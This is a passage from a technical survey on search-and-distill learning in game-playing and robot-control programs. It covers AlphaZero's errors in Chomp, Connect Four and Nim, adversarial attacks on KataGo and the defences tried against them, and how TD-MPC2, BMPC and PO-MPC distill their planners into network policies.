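AlphaZero was also tested on Chomp, a two-player game on a grid of squares. Players take turns removing one of the remaining squares and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. The first player can always win. In positions where a winning move existed, AlphaZero found one 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. Its first move was wrong in every game on both boards. It did better later in the game, when fewer squares were left.

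On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, by contrast, the games Kong and colleagues print contain no errors. But square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. AlphaZero used this strategy, so its games contained almost none of the irregular shapes that make Chomp difficult, and they provide little evidence of general skill at the game.

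To find out what was going wrong on the other boards, the team added the solver's best moves as a second training target for the network's policy. They kept the network, self-play, search and value targets the same.

| Game | Solver's best move chosen, standard training | With solver labels | Error-free games with labels | Best move in randomly reached positions, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
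| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The 10×11 result shows that the network was large enough to play the first player's side of these games perfectly, so network capacity can't explain why standard training failed there. More likely, the searches didn't supply good enough targets. If the network can't distinguish winning positions from losing ones early in the game, a search that relies on its values won't find the winning first move, and the next network has nothing better to learn from.

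The value targets also contained errors. In the Connect Four games, players won from 14.4% of the positions that were lost under perfect play, because their opponents made mistakes. Training on those results teaches the network to evaluate lost positions as wins. Solver labels did not fix this directly, since they affected only the policy targets. With them, the share rose slightly, to 17.4%.

The experiment doesn't show how much the loop could have learned without help. Solver labels contain information that none of the program's own searches had found. The network also missed winning moves in 6 of the 35 randomly reached positions on the 10×11 board, so it may have learned the positions that come up in good games without learning how to play Chomp in general. That board has only 352,716 positions, few enough for memorization to help a great deal. Training was also short, at 7,000 games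 for each Chomp run and 14,000 for each Connect Four run, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Kong and colleagues didn't vary the size of the network or the search budget, so more training or larger searches might have produced better targets without a solver.

### Learning from one move of lookahead

Boige and colleagues tried to improve the training signal without solver labels and with even less search. Their program has a value network but no policy network, and it learns from its own games.

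1. In the current position, the network evaluates the position that each legal move leads to.
2. The value of the best move becomes the training target for the current position.
3. The program plays that best move or, with a probability of 0.3, a random one.
4. After 128 moves in each of 128 parallel games, the network trains on a sample of stored positions and targets, and the process repeats.

This is value iteration with a network in place of the table. It is also about the weakest search-and-distill loop possible, because each search looks one move ahead and the network learns only the value the search returns.

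The team compared the one-step method with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, using budgets from 32 to 512 simulations per move for AlphaZero. Both methods used the same network body and the same number of training positions and updates. The one-step method learned more accurate values in both games. Larger searches improved AlphaZero's values, but even at 512 simulations they were less accurate than the one-step method's.

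The one-step program played AlphaZero with 512 simulations to test whether better values led to better moves. A win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The one-step program averaged −0.09 in Connect Four, making it slightly weaker, and +0.38 in Hex, where it won about 69% of the games. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. For Connect Four, it trained in about two hours and AlphaZero with 512 simulations took about two days, although the machines differed.

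AlphaZero's value targets probably explain part of this difference. They come from games in which both players sometimes choose weaker moves to explore, so a lost position can count as won. The one-step method uses the value of the best move as its target even when it plays a random one, so exploration affects which positions it learns about but doesn't directly distort their targets.

Bootstrapping can compound errors, as in the two-state example where the value estimates grew without limit. But Boige and colleagues saw no such failure in 20 training runs on each game, and they suggest that taking turns may help cancel the errors.

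Boige and colleagues start from the fact that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose this adds 0.05 to every backup. In a single-player problem with no discounting, each value includes the excess from the step after it, so the error grows to 0.5 after ten backups. In a two-player game, each value enters the previous position's target with its sign reversed. A value that is 0.05 too high for the player to move makes the previous position look 0.05 too low for the other player, and the new excess of 0.05 cancels that. The error then alternates between 0.05 and 0 instead of building up. They present this as a hypothesis, which they did not test. Even if it is correct, the cancellation applies only to errors that come from choosing the highest estimate, and it would not remove mistaken evaluations of a particular kind of position.

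The team also put the one-step program's values into AlphaZero's search, keeping AlphaZero's policy as the prior. This reduced the number of matches in which the program got a worse result than it should have, in both games and at every search budget. So the one-step program's values were better for AlphaZero's search than AlphaZero's own, and they could support a stronger search than the one that produced them.

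In the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-step program kept improving during training but remained weaker than agents from MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style system, which searched with 200 simulations per move. One-step lookahead evaluates each legal move once and can't look further along promising lines. But MiniZero's search became stronger in both games when it used the one-step program's values. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values. They have not tested this in chess or full-size Go, and they had no solver for Othello or 9×9 Go to measure how far either program was from perfect play.

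### Nim and the odd-even problem

Nim has far fewer positions than Connect Four or Hex, and a short calculation solves it. Write the size of each heap in binary. The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of ones, and otherwise has a move that makes every column even. Zhou and Riis use heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 in one of their tests:

```
1 = 0001
3 = 0011
5 = 0101
5 = 0101
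9 = 1001
```

From left to right, the columns contain one, two, one and five ones. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. This leaves two (0010), and the columns then contain zero, two, two and four ones.

For each column, the network must tell odd from even, a task known as parity. Parity is difficult for neural networks because partial information is useless. In chess or Go, most of the board usually shows roughly who is ahead, so a network can start with rough patterns and refine them. In Nim, one hidden heap can leave the result completely uncertain. A network that has learned nearly all of the rule may do no better than guessing, so it gets little feedback until it has learned the whole rule.

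Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, using 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move respectively. The value network correctly identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. Elo ratings against earlier versions of the program rose in all three games, although they eventually levelled off with seven heaps. The ratings could therefore rise even when the value network had learned almost nothing about who was winning.

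More search did not always help. In the position above, the network gave a losing move a prior of 97.4%. The winning move received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in the first 4.2 million. The most likely moves all had strongly negative values, so one correct evaluation of the winning move would have drawn the search towards it, and the value network must have evaluated that move wrongly too. At the start of the seven-heap game, the program also failed to settle on any of the three winning moves after more than four million simulations. That game has only 645,120 positions, so a simple program would have solved it with far less computation by working backwards through a table.

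Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test whether the training loop or the network was responsible. They first replaced the five-heap program's network with lookup tables, which store each position separately and can represent any strategy. The policy table chose a winning move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate, while the values were about as accurate as before. The searches therefore contained information that the policy network had not learned. But the table didn't reach perfect play either, so the network was not the only limitation.

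For the second experiment, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. With the original network, the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This fits their view that parity was the main obstacle, but the new game is also much easier in other ways, since the best strategy is to take one counter at a time.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that poor training targets limited the program, while Zhou and Riis blame the network. In a search-and-distill loop, each problem can cause the other, because a network that generalizes badly gives the search poor values, and the search then produces poor targets for the network. Solver labels broke this cycle in 10×11 Chomp, and lookup tables partly broke it in five-heap Nim.

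Chess programs can have similar blind spots. Zhou and Riis describe a position in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million nodes. A conventional chess search, which doesn't use a learned prior to choose which moves to examine, would typically find it almost at once.

### Why similar programs get such different results

Results differ most in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros's AlphaZero came within 10 Elo points of perfect play, while Kong and colleagues' version made errors in every game. One difference was the amount of training. The table below compares how many positions each program generated during training. The Hex figure is Jones's upper limit, and the others are estimates from the published training settings.

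| Program | Game | Training positions | Result against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 9×9 Hex | up to 2 billion | level in matches |
| Neumann and Gros, largest networks | Connect Four | 65 million | within 10 Elo points |
| Boige and colleagues, AlphaZero | Connect Four | 150 million | some results worse than they should have been |
| Kong and colleagues, standard training | Connect Four | 0.5 million | errors in every game |

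Neumann and Gros used about 130 times as many positions as Kong and colleagues, which could explain much of the gap. But Boige and colleagues' AlphaZero used even more and still made mistakes, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

The tests also differed. Boige and colleagues began each game after four moves, using 406 different openings, some of which a good player would avoid. Neumann and Gros measured results in whole games, where a strong player can stick to familiar lines. Their networks did much worse when compared with the solver on randomly generated positions. Even the largest networks' policies were far from the solver's, and the accuracy of the values barely changed with network size. The random-position test was also stricter because it accepted only the fastest wins and slowest losses and used the networks without search, whereas the Elo ratings came from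 play with 300 simulations per move.

A program can misjudge the value of many positions and still play nearly perfectly, partly because of which positions it misjudges. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in self-play. A few early positions came up very often, and most positions came up rarely. The value network was most accurate on the common positions, even though the rare ones tend to be closer to the end of the game and are much easier for an ordinary solver. This works well in Connect Four because the network learns the openings, which are too complicated to search, and the search can handle many of the late positions by itself.

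That balance can break down in other games. In Oware, where players capture seeds from rows of pits, and in checkers, Neumann and Gros found that networks above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so a relatively small set of late positions comes up often. In Oware, larger networks predicted these late positions better and the openings worse. The largest network at first improved on the openings, then lost some of that knowledge as training continued. Oware agents reached higher ratings with different training settings, so the game doesn't make this decline unavoidable. Still, a larger network and more training won't necessarily bring a program closer to perfect play.

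A game's structure matters more than its size. Hex on a 7×7 board has about 10²² positions, yet small searches were enough to match the solver. Nim with seven heaps has fewer than a million, but the same kind of loop learned almost nothing about who was winning. In Hex and Connect Four, a network can learn useful patterns from parts of the board and improve them gradually. These small gains can accumulate because a slightly better network produces slightly better searches. In Nim, and to some extent in Chomp, a rough idea of the winning rule may help no more than having none, so the first round of training does little to improve the second.

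In games where the loop works, the remaining errors are probably in positions that self-play rarely reaches. An opponent that plays normally may never find them, but opponents trained to look for them have beaten superhuman Go programs.

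## Go programs that lose to trained adversaries

No opponent can systematically beat a perfect player at Go. Leaving draws aside, one colour always wins under perfect play, so a perfect player who alternates colours wins at least half of its games against anyone. A player's exploitability is the most any opponent could gain over the result of perfect play. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game with about $10^{172}$ positions, but any actual opponent's win rate sets a minimum. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against a player, that player's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

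Ordinary ratings don't measure how well a Go program plays against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo's training website calculates its ratings from about two million games, all between KataGo networks, and warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated as a result. None of those networks was trained to exploit the others.

### Training an opponent to find mistakes

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained against KataGo using a modified version of KataGo's training loop. The adversary starts with a random network, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When its tree search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it draws a move from KataGo's policy network. The search therefore looks for good replies to KataGo rather than to a perfect opponent. The method requires running KataGo's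 network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights.

An adversary with random weights would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so the team first trained it against an early snapshot of the program. They switched to later snapshots and larger searches as the adversary's win rate rose.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. After the team added a hand-written rule to KataGo against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

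Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. It still won 82% when KataGo used a million simulations and 72% at ten million, although each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. The adversary used 600 simulations, and larger searches didn't help it.

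Ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Going from 4,096 simulations to ten million gained KataGo about 460 Elo points against the adversary, or roughly 40 per doubling, compared with about 240 per doubling in ordinary games at smaller budgets. The comparison is rough because returns may shrink at larger budgets in ordinary games too, but search clearly wasn't an efficient defence.

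Amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. No single rating scale can represent that cycle. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it thousands of points below.

### Rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically plays elsewhere, and its estimated probability of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

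People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

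Other players have since beaten several more Go programs this way, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo's weights. The automated adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search still used KataGo's network to predict those programs' moves.

### Three defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. Five months later, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move. Testing a network against a known attack is therefore much weaker than testing it against an adversary that can keep learning.

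Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, applied the stronger test to three defences:

- **Hand-made positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to self-play, until a few tenths of a percent of games started from them.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** Tseng's team alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In KataGo's turns, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
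- **A different network.** Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. The team trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, entirely on its own self-play.

They then trained new adversaries, usually by continuing from older ones. The table shows the adversaries that did best against large searches. Each adversary used 600 simulations per move.

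| Defended program | Adversary's wins against 4,096 simulations | Adversary's wins against 65,536 simulations | Adversary's total training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

All four adversaries won by capturing rings. The last compute figure is high because the transformer had a short training run and the adversary's total includes the compute used for the original attack. The extra training aimed at the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

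Giving the defended programs sixteen times as much search lowered the adversaries' win rates by 17 to 38 percentage points. But the programs needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves with a fixed search budget.

KataGo's developer added hand-made positions from the adversary that beat the December 2023 network. This cut that adversary's win rate from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. A new adversary beat the May network after 293 GPU-days of further training, compared with about 41,500 GPU-days for KataGo's own training.

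Repeated adversarial training gave partial protection. With 256 simulations, KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. One validation adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games against the final version when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The training also made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary games at 4,096 simulations, though it was still far stronger than any human.

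### Why self-play leaves these errors uncorrected

If both copies of KataGo evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so self-play doesn't expose the mistake. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, a forum post about these experiments, a KataGo developer explains that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. They also vary greatly in size, the state of the group inside, and how many free points each group has. Skill at ordinary capturing races doesn't transfer well enough to cover them all.

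Search repeats the network's misjudgment unless its simulations reach the capture or a position the network judges correctly. Tseng and colleagues point out that the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can set up a capture too many moves ahead for even a larger search to reach.

Search works better against attacks that exploit a shallow blind spot. One adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo could take one stone back in most similar positions, but here a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. According to the KataGo developer, this rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the rule did. The blind spot was only two or three moves deep, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply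 once KataGo used more than about 1,000 simulations.

Search can also correct some errors about rings. In an 11×11 position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning after 512 simulations. Moving one stone to break the ring reduced White's estimated chance to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 simulations, the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%.

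The transformer showed a similar gap in an ordinary opening when it played professionals. It lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness until the developers added positions from the sequence to training, which Tseng's team hadn't done.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. During repeated adversarial training, rings appeared in a large share of KataGo's games, yet it still failed against new variants that look nearly identical to a human and call for the same defence. The network needed both more examples and a better way to generalize from them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses provides little variety. But they didn't test training against a varied population of opponents, and the cause could be a more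 general limitation of deep learning.

### Defences since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to imitate human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on openings from 24 recorded games of the original adversary, with a ring of stones already in each opening. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. This suggests that the mixed design recognizes rings better, but it doesn't show how the design would fare after self-play or against an adversary trained to beat it.

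The KataGo project released stronger convolutional networks in March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a transformer-based design followed later that year. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries. They may be more robust than the networks Tseng's team attacked, but neither higher ratings nor the change to transformers would establish that.

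### How narrow the failures are

These attacks reveal little about how KataGo plays against opponents who don't know them. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He said beforehand that humans couldn't beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin lost the first game and won the other two (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

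Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the gap between humans and the program in ordinary play may be smaller than they believed. But the match isn't evidence of a blind spot, because even a perfect player can lose when starting two stones behind, and Shin reportedly won through territory, accurate opening play and a well-timed fight.

The attacks also depend on board size. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries couldn't make their characteristic attacks work on boards smaller than 11×11. KataGo's developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively but not rigorously solved, with KataGo finding most of the best opening lines. On a small board, self-play can cover more of the important positions, and search doesn't need to go as deep. The near-perfect results in small solved games are therefore compatible with serious errors on a full-size board.

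More training of the same kind didn't remove the weakness. Tseng's team tested snapshots of the transformer, and of a convolutional network trained in a similar way, against the original adversary. Both networks became more vulnerable as they gained hundreds of Elo points in ordinary play. This may be partly because an adversary trained to beat strong programs is less effective against weak ones.

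In Go, small searches accumulate into superhuman play on the positions that self-play visits and on others similar enough for the network to generalize, but they don't reliably improve play elsewhere. Whether KataGo looks close to optimal depends partly on who chooses the positions, because an adversary deliberately steers the game towards errors that training hasn't corrected. In robot control, a planner that maximizes estimated value can steer towards such errors without any opponent.

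## TD-MPC and planning for continuous control

A robot's motors accept any setting within a range, so a planner can't list the possible actions the way a chess program lists legal moves. One simulated humanoid used in much of this research needs 61 numbers to specify each action. Even with three settings per number, the planner would have about $10^{29}$ actions to choose from at every step.

TD-MPC2 plans by drawing a few hundred short action sequences, trying them in a learned model, and shifting its sampling towards those that score best. Like MuZero, it learns its model, value function and network policy from its own experience, but it doesn't distill the planner's choices into the policy. Several later programs do, and comparing them with TD-MPC2 shows how much distillation matters.

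### One decision in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 has five learned parts. An encoder turns the robot's sensor readings into a latent state $z$, a list of 512 numbers. A dynamics function predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward function predicts the immediate reward. A network policy $p$ proposes actions. A value function $Q(z,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ and then following $p$.

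At each step, the program plans as follows:

1. Encode the current sensor readings as $z_0$.
2. Set up a Gaussian distribution over sequences of three actions, centred on the previous plan shifted forward by one step.
3. Take 512 sequences, 24 of them from the network policy and the rest from the Gaussian.
4. Run each sequence through the dynamics function and give it the score

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat r_2 + \gamma^3 Q(z_3, p(z_3)),$$

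where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$.

5. Keep the 64 best sequences, weight each by the exponential of its score, and move the Gaussian's mean and spread to match the weighted sequences.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been six rounds, or eight if an action has 20 or more numbers.
7. Execute the first action of the final plan, read the sensors and start again.

The sampling and reweighting method is called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). The agent executes only the first action before planning again, which makes the whole procedure a form of model predictive control (MPC).

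As an example of one round of reweighting, suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, and three sequences remain after step 5. Their first actions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their scores are 10, 11 and 12. If each extra point multiplies a sequence's weight by $e$, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The new mean is 0.67 and the new standard deviation is 0.20, so the next round samples mostly near the two better actions.

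TD-MPC2 plans only three actions ahead. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that learn to stand, walk and run, it holds each action for two time steps, so a plan covers 6 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A value function estimates the reward after that. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every decision, the three predicted rewards add 2.97 to a plan's score and the final value adds 97. If the value function overestimates the final value of one plan by 3%, the error is about as large as the three predicted rewards combined.

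### How the policy learns

Training adjusts TD-MPC2's policy to choose actions with the highest estimated value $Q(z, p(z))$, plus a bonus for staying somewhat random. People often describe this as distilling the planner, but the planner's actions don't appear in the objective. The value function learns from the target

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1})).$$

The planner chooses the action that produces the reward $r_t$, but the target uses the network policy to choose the next action. The value function therefore estimates the network policy's return without planning, whereas AlphaZero's values reflect play with search.

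In TD-MPC2, the planner influences the policy only through the data it collects. If the planner finds a good action, the value function can learn that the action is good, and the policy may then move towards it. But the policy improves by gradient ascent on the estimated values. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the policy may settle on a different local maximum from the planner's, especially when actions have many dimensions.

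In policy iteration terms, each training round improves the policy by about one step of lookahead. The planner improves on the policy further when the robot acts, but the next training round doesn't start from the planner's behaviour. Gains can still accumulate across rounds, as they do in reinforcement learning without a planner, but the planner has to recompute most of its improvement at every decision.

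On hard tasks, this leaves a wide distillation gap. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* tracked TD-MPC2 with and without its planner on three running tasks. With a simple two-legged walker, the network alone performed nearly as well as the full program. With a humanoid or a dog, the network improved little while the full program reached high scores, and the planner's estimated advantage over the network's proposals kept growing during training. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found the same pattern across more tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 without it. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 67% with the planner and 38% without.

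KataGo's networks and its full program improved together while the gap between them stayed wide, so a gap like this isn't always a sign of trouble. It is more harmful in TD-MPC2, because the planner relies on the value function for everything beyond its third action, and that function estimates the returns of a much weaker controller than the one that acts.

### Errors that the planner leaves uncorrected

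*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the average reward its network policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high in Hopper-Stand, where a one-legged robot with four action dimensions has to stay upright, and 231% too high in Dog-Trot. They were 746% too high on the 61-dimensional humanoid's Slide task and 2,159% too high on its Run task.

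An overestimate of 2,159% means the value function predicted about 23 times the reward the network actually received. The percentage may look so large because a network that soon falls over receives very little reward. Still, errors of this size can easily change which plan scores best.

When a policy goes where the value function wrongly predicts high rewards, it collects low rewards there, which usually brings the estimate down. In TD-MPC2, however, the planner chooses the robot's actions, and it may avoid bad states that the policy network would enter. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, call this difference between the planner and the policy network "actor divergence". It makes value estimates unreliable for actions that the policy network favours but the planner rarely takes, and the policy network then learns from those estimates.

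Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small graph. A simplified version has two end states. One gives a reward of 10, and the other gives a reward of 1 but has an estimated value of 20. The program can look one step ahead and has access to the reward for each step.

- Starting on the left, both finishes are one step away. The planner sees the true rewards and takes the 10. It never visits the other finish, so the estimate of 20 survives.
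- Starting on the right, the finishes are two steps away. The planner has to use estimated values for the states in between, which have inherited the 20, and it heads for the finish that pays 1.

A policy that followed the value estimates would have gone to the overrated finish from the left, received 1 and corrected the estimate. Because the planner made better decisions on the left, it took longer to make this correction, which it needed on the right.

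In a real task, random exploration would sometimes reach the overrated states too. Lin and colleagues argue that this happens too slowly, because value errors build up over rounds of training and make the planner and the network diverge further.

### A bound that is too loose to settle the question

Their theoretical argument is a bound on how far apart the two can get. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference, over all states, between what the planner and the network earn after round $k$. With a planning horizon of $H$ steps, the theorem gives

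$$\delta_k \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma^H}\left[2C + \varepsilon_p + (1+\gamma^H)\,\delta_{k-1} + \frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma^{H-1})}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ is how far the planner falls short of the best plan, $\varepsilon$ is the largest value error, and $C$ collects the effects of errors in the learned model, all in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 3$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula multiplies each error as follows:

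| Error in the previous round | Multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| Planner's shortfall from the best plan | 34 |
| Gap between planner and network | 66 |
| Value error | 13,200 |
| Model error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 19,800 |

The factor of 34 is the sum $1 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^6 + \dots$, which multiplies the loss from one mistake to give the total discounted loss if the planner repeats it every three steps forever. The other factors also include this sum, and the last two are so large because each value represents about 100 steps of reward.

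Under these assumptions, the gap can't exceed 100. A value error of just 0.01 raises the bound to 132, so the theorem rules out nothing. The bound is also uninformative if the previous gap was only 2. Lin and colleagues call the bound quite loose because it assumes the worst error in every state. The actual gap could be zero, so the bound doesn't support their conclusion that a relatively large gap is always to be expected.

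Their experiments are better evidence. They trained TD-MPC2 on the humanoid Run task with planning horizons of one and three. With a horizon of one, the value error grew almost steadily for two million training steps. With a horizon of three, it grew faster at first and then slowed, and the robot ended with better scores. The bound also has smaller multipliers for the longer horizon, but agreement on one task is weak support for the bound.

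A related bound may explain how TD-MPC2 performs well on many tasks despite inaccurate value estimates. In the worst case, a three-step planner is about a third as sensitive to a given value error as a policy that looks one step ahead.

### Training the network on the planner's actions

The obvious fix is to train the network to act more like the planner. Lin and colleagues' TD-M(PC)² does this by changing fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2. The policy still maximizes estimated value, but an extra term in its training objective favors actions that were likely under the planner's stored distributions. With this change, the value estimates came much closer to the rewards the network earned. The average score more than doubled on 14 humanoid tasks and rose slightly on seven DeepMind Control tasks.

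Another version, whose policy only copied the planner and ignored the value estimates, did nearly as well on the two tasks where it was tested. Training the policy to increase the learned values therefore added little on those tasks, and copying was enough to pass the planner's improvements on to the policy.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* introduces BMPC, which trains its policy network only by imitating the planner. This makes it a full case of expert iteration, with MPPI as the expert. BMPC stores the planner's distribution over first actions, including its mean and spread, and trains the network to match it. The value function learns to predict the return the improved network would get.

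Copying stored plans can make the policy worse, because plans from early in training came from a weaker network and poorer values. MuZero-style programs can plan again for nearly every example before training on it, but that would be very slow here. BMPC instead takes 20 stored examples after every ten updates, plans for them again and stores the new plans. Each update trains on 256 examples, so the number replanned is about 0.8% of the number trained on, compared with 99% in earlier programs. This adds 10% to 20% to the training time. Replanning less often made the results clearly worse on the tasks tested, while replanning more often helped little.

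BMPC's network performed nearly as well without the planner as with it, even on the dog and humanoid tasks where TD-MPC2's network had struggled. Spieler and Behnke also found a small gap on six DeepMind Control tasks with camera images as input, where BMPC averaged 504 with the planner and 487 without it. TD-MPC2's gap, 657 versus 367, was far larger, though the two aren't strictly comparable because they were measured on different tasks.

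BMPC also learned faster than TD-MPC2. On seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks, it needed an average of 90,000 simulation steps to reach a score of 795, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

In a further experiment, BMPC gave TD-MPC2 a second network that copied the planner. This network's proposals guided MPPI, but the values were still learned from the old policy. This didn't help, even though the proposals were better. Performance improved only when the values also estimated the returns from following the copying network. On these two running tasks, then, the planner benefited mainly from better estimates of what would happen after its third action.

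### Between copying and maximizing

Pure copying also has limits, because the network can learn only from plans that MPPI has already found, and the stored plans come from many different versions of the program. BOOM, from Zhan and colleagues, therefore trains its policy both to maximize estimated value and to copy stored planner actions, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. The weighting reduces the influence of poor old plans, but it uses the same value function, which may be wrong, so it can also favour actions whose values are overestimated.

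Serra-Gomez and colleagues put these programs on a single scale. In their framework, PO-MPC, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$Q(z,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{planner}}),$$

averaged over its own actions. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy ignores the planner, as in TD-MPC2. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches BMPC's pure copying. The penalty works in the opposite direction from the one in AlphaZero's search, which keeps the search close to the network. Here it keeps the network close to the search.

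The team tested several values on 7 dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 14 tasks from HumanoidBench, which uses the 61-dimensional robot. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Weight on copying ($\lambda$) | Program | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TD-MPC2 | 886 | 255 |
| 0.1 | PO-MPC | 940 | 532 |
| 1 | PO-MPC | 939 | 723 |
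| 9 | PO-MPC | 938 | 744 |
| no value term | BMPC | 936 | 590 |

Any amount of copying helped, and on HumanoidBench a mixture did best. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap heavily, at 438 to 912 for the best result and 261 to 868 for BMPC. The advantage is clearer on some individual tasks. In Balance-Simple, where the robot balances on an unstable board, TD-MPC2 scored 66, BMPC scored 87, and PO-MPC with $\lambda = 9$ scored 690.

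Serra-Gomez and colleagues suggest that pure copying settles too early on one way of acting and stops exploring. They train an intermediate network to imitate the stored plans, and keep the policy close to that network instead of to the plans. This smooths out disagreements between old and new plans, and it performed as well as or better than using the stored plans directly. They also found that BMPC's published code uses the reverse of the KL divergence described in its paper. The code's version concentrates the policy on one of several conflicting plans instead of spreading it over all of them.

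### Five programs on humanoid tasks

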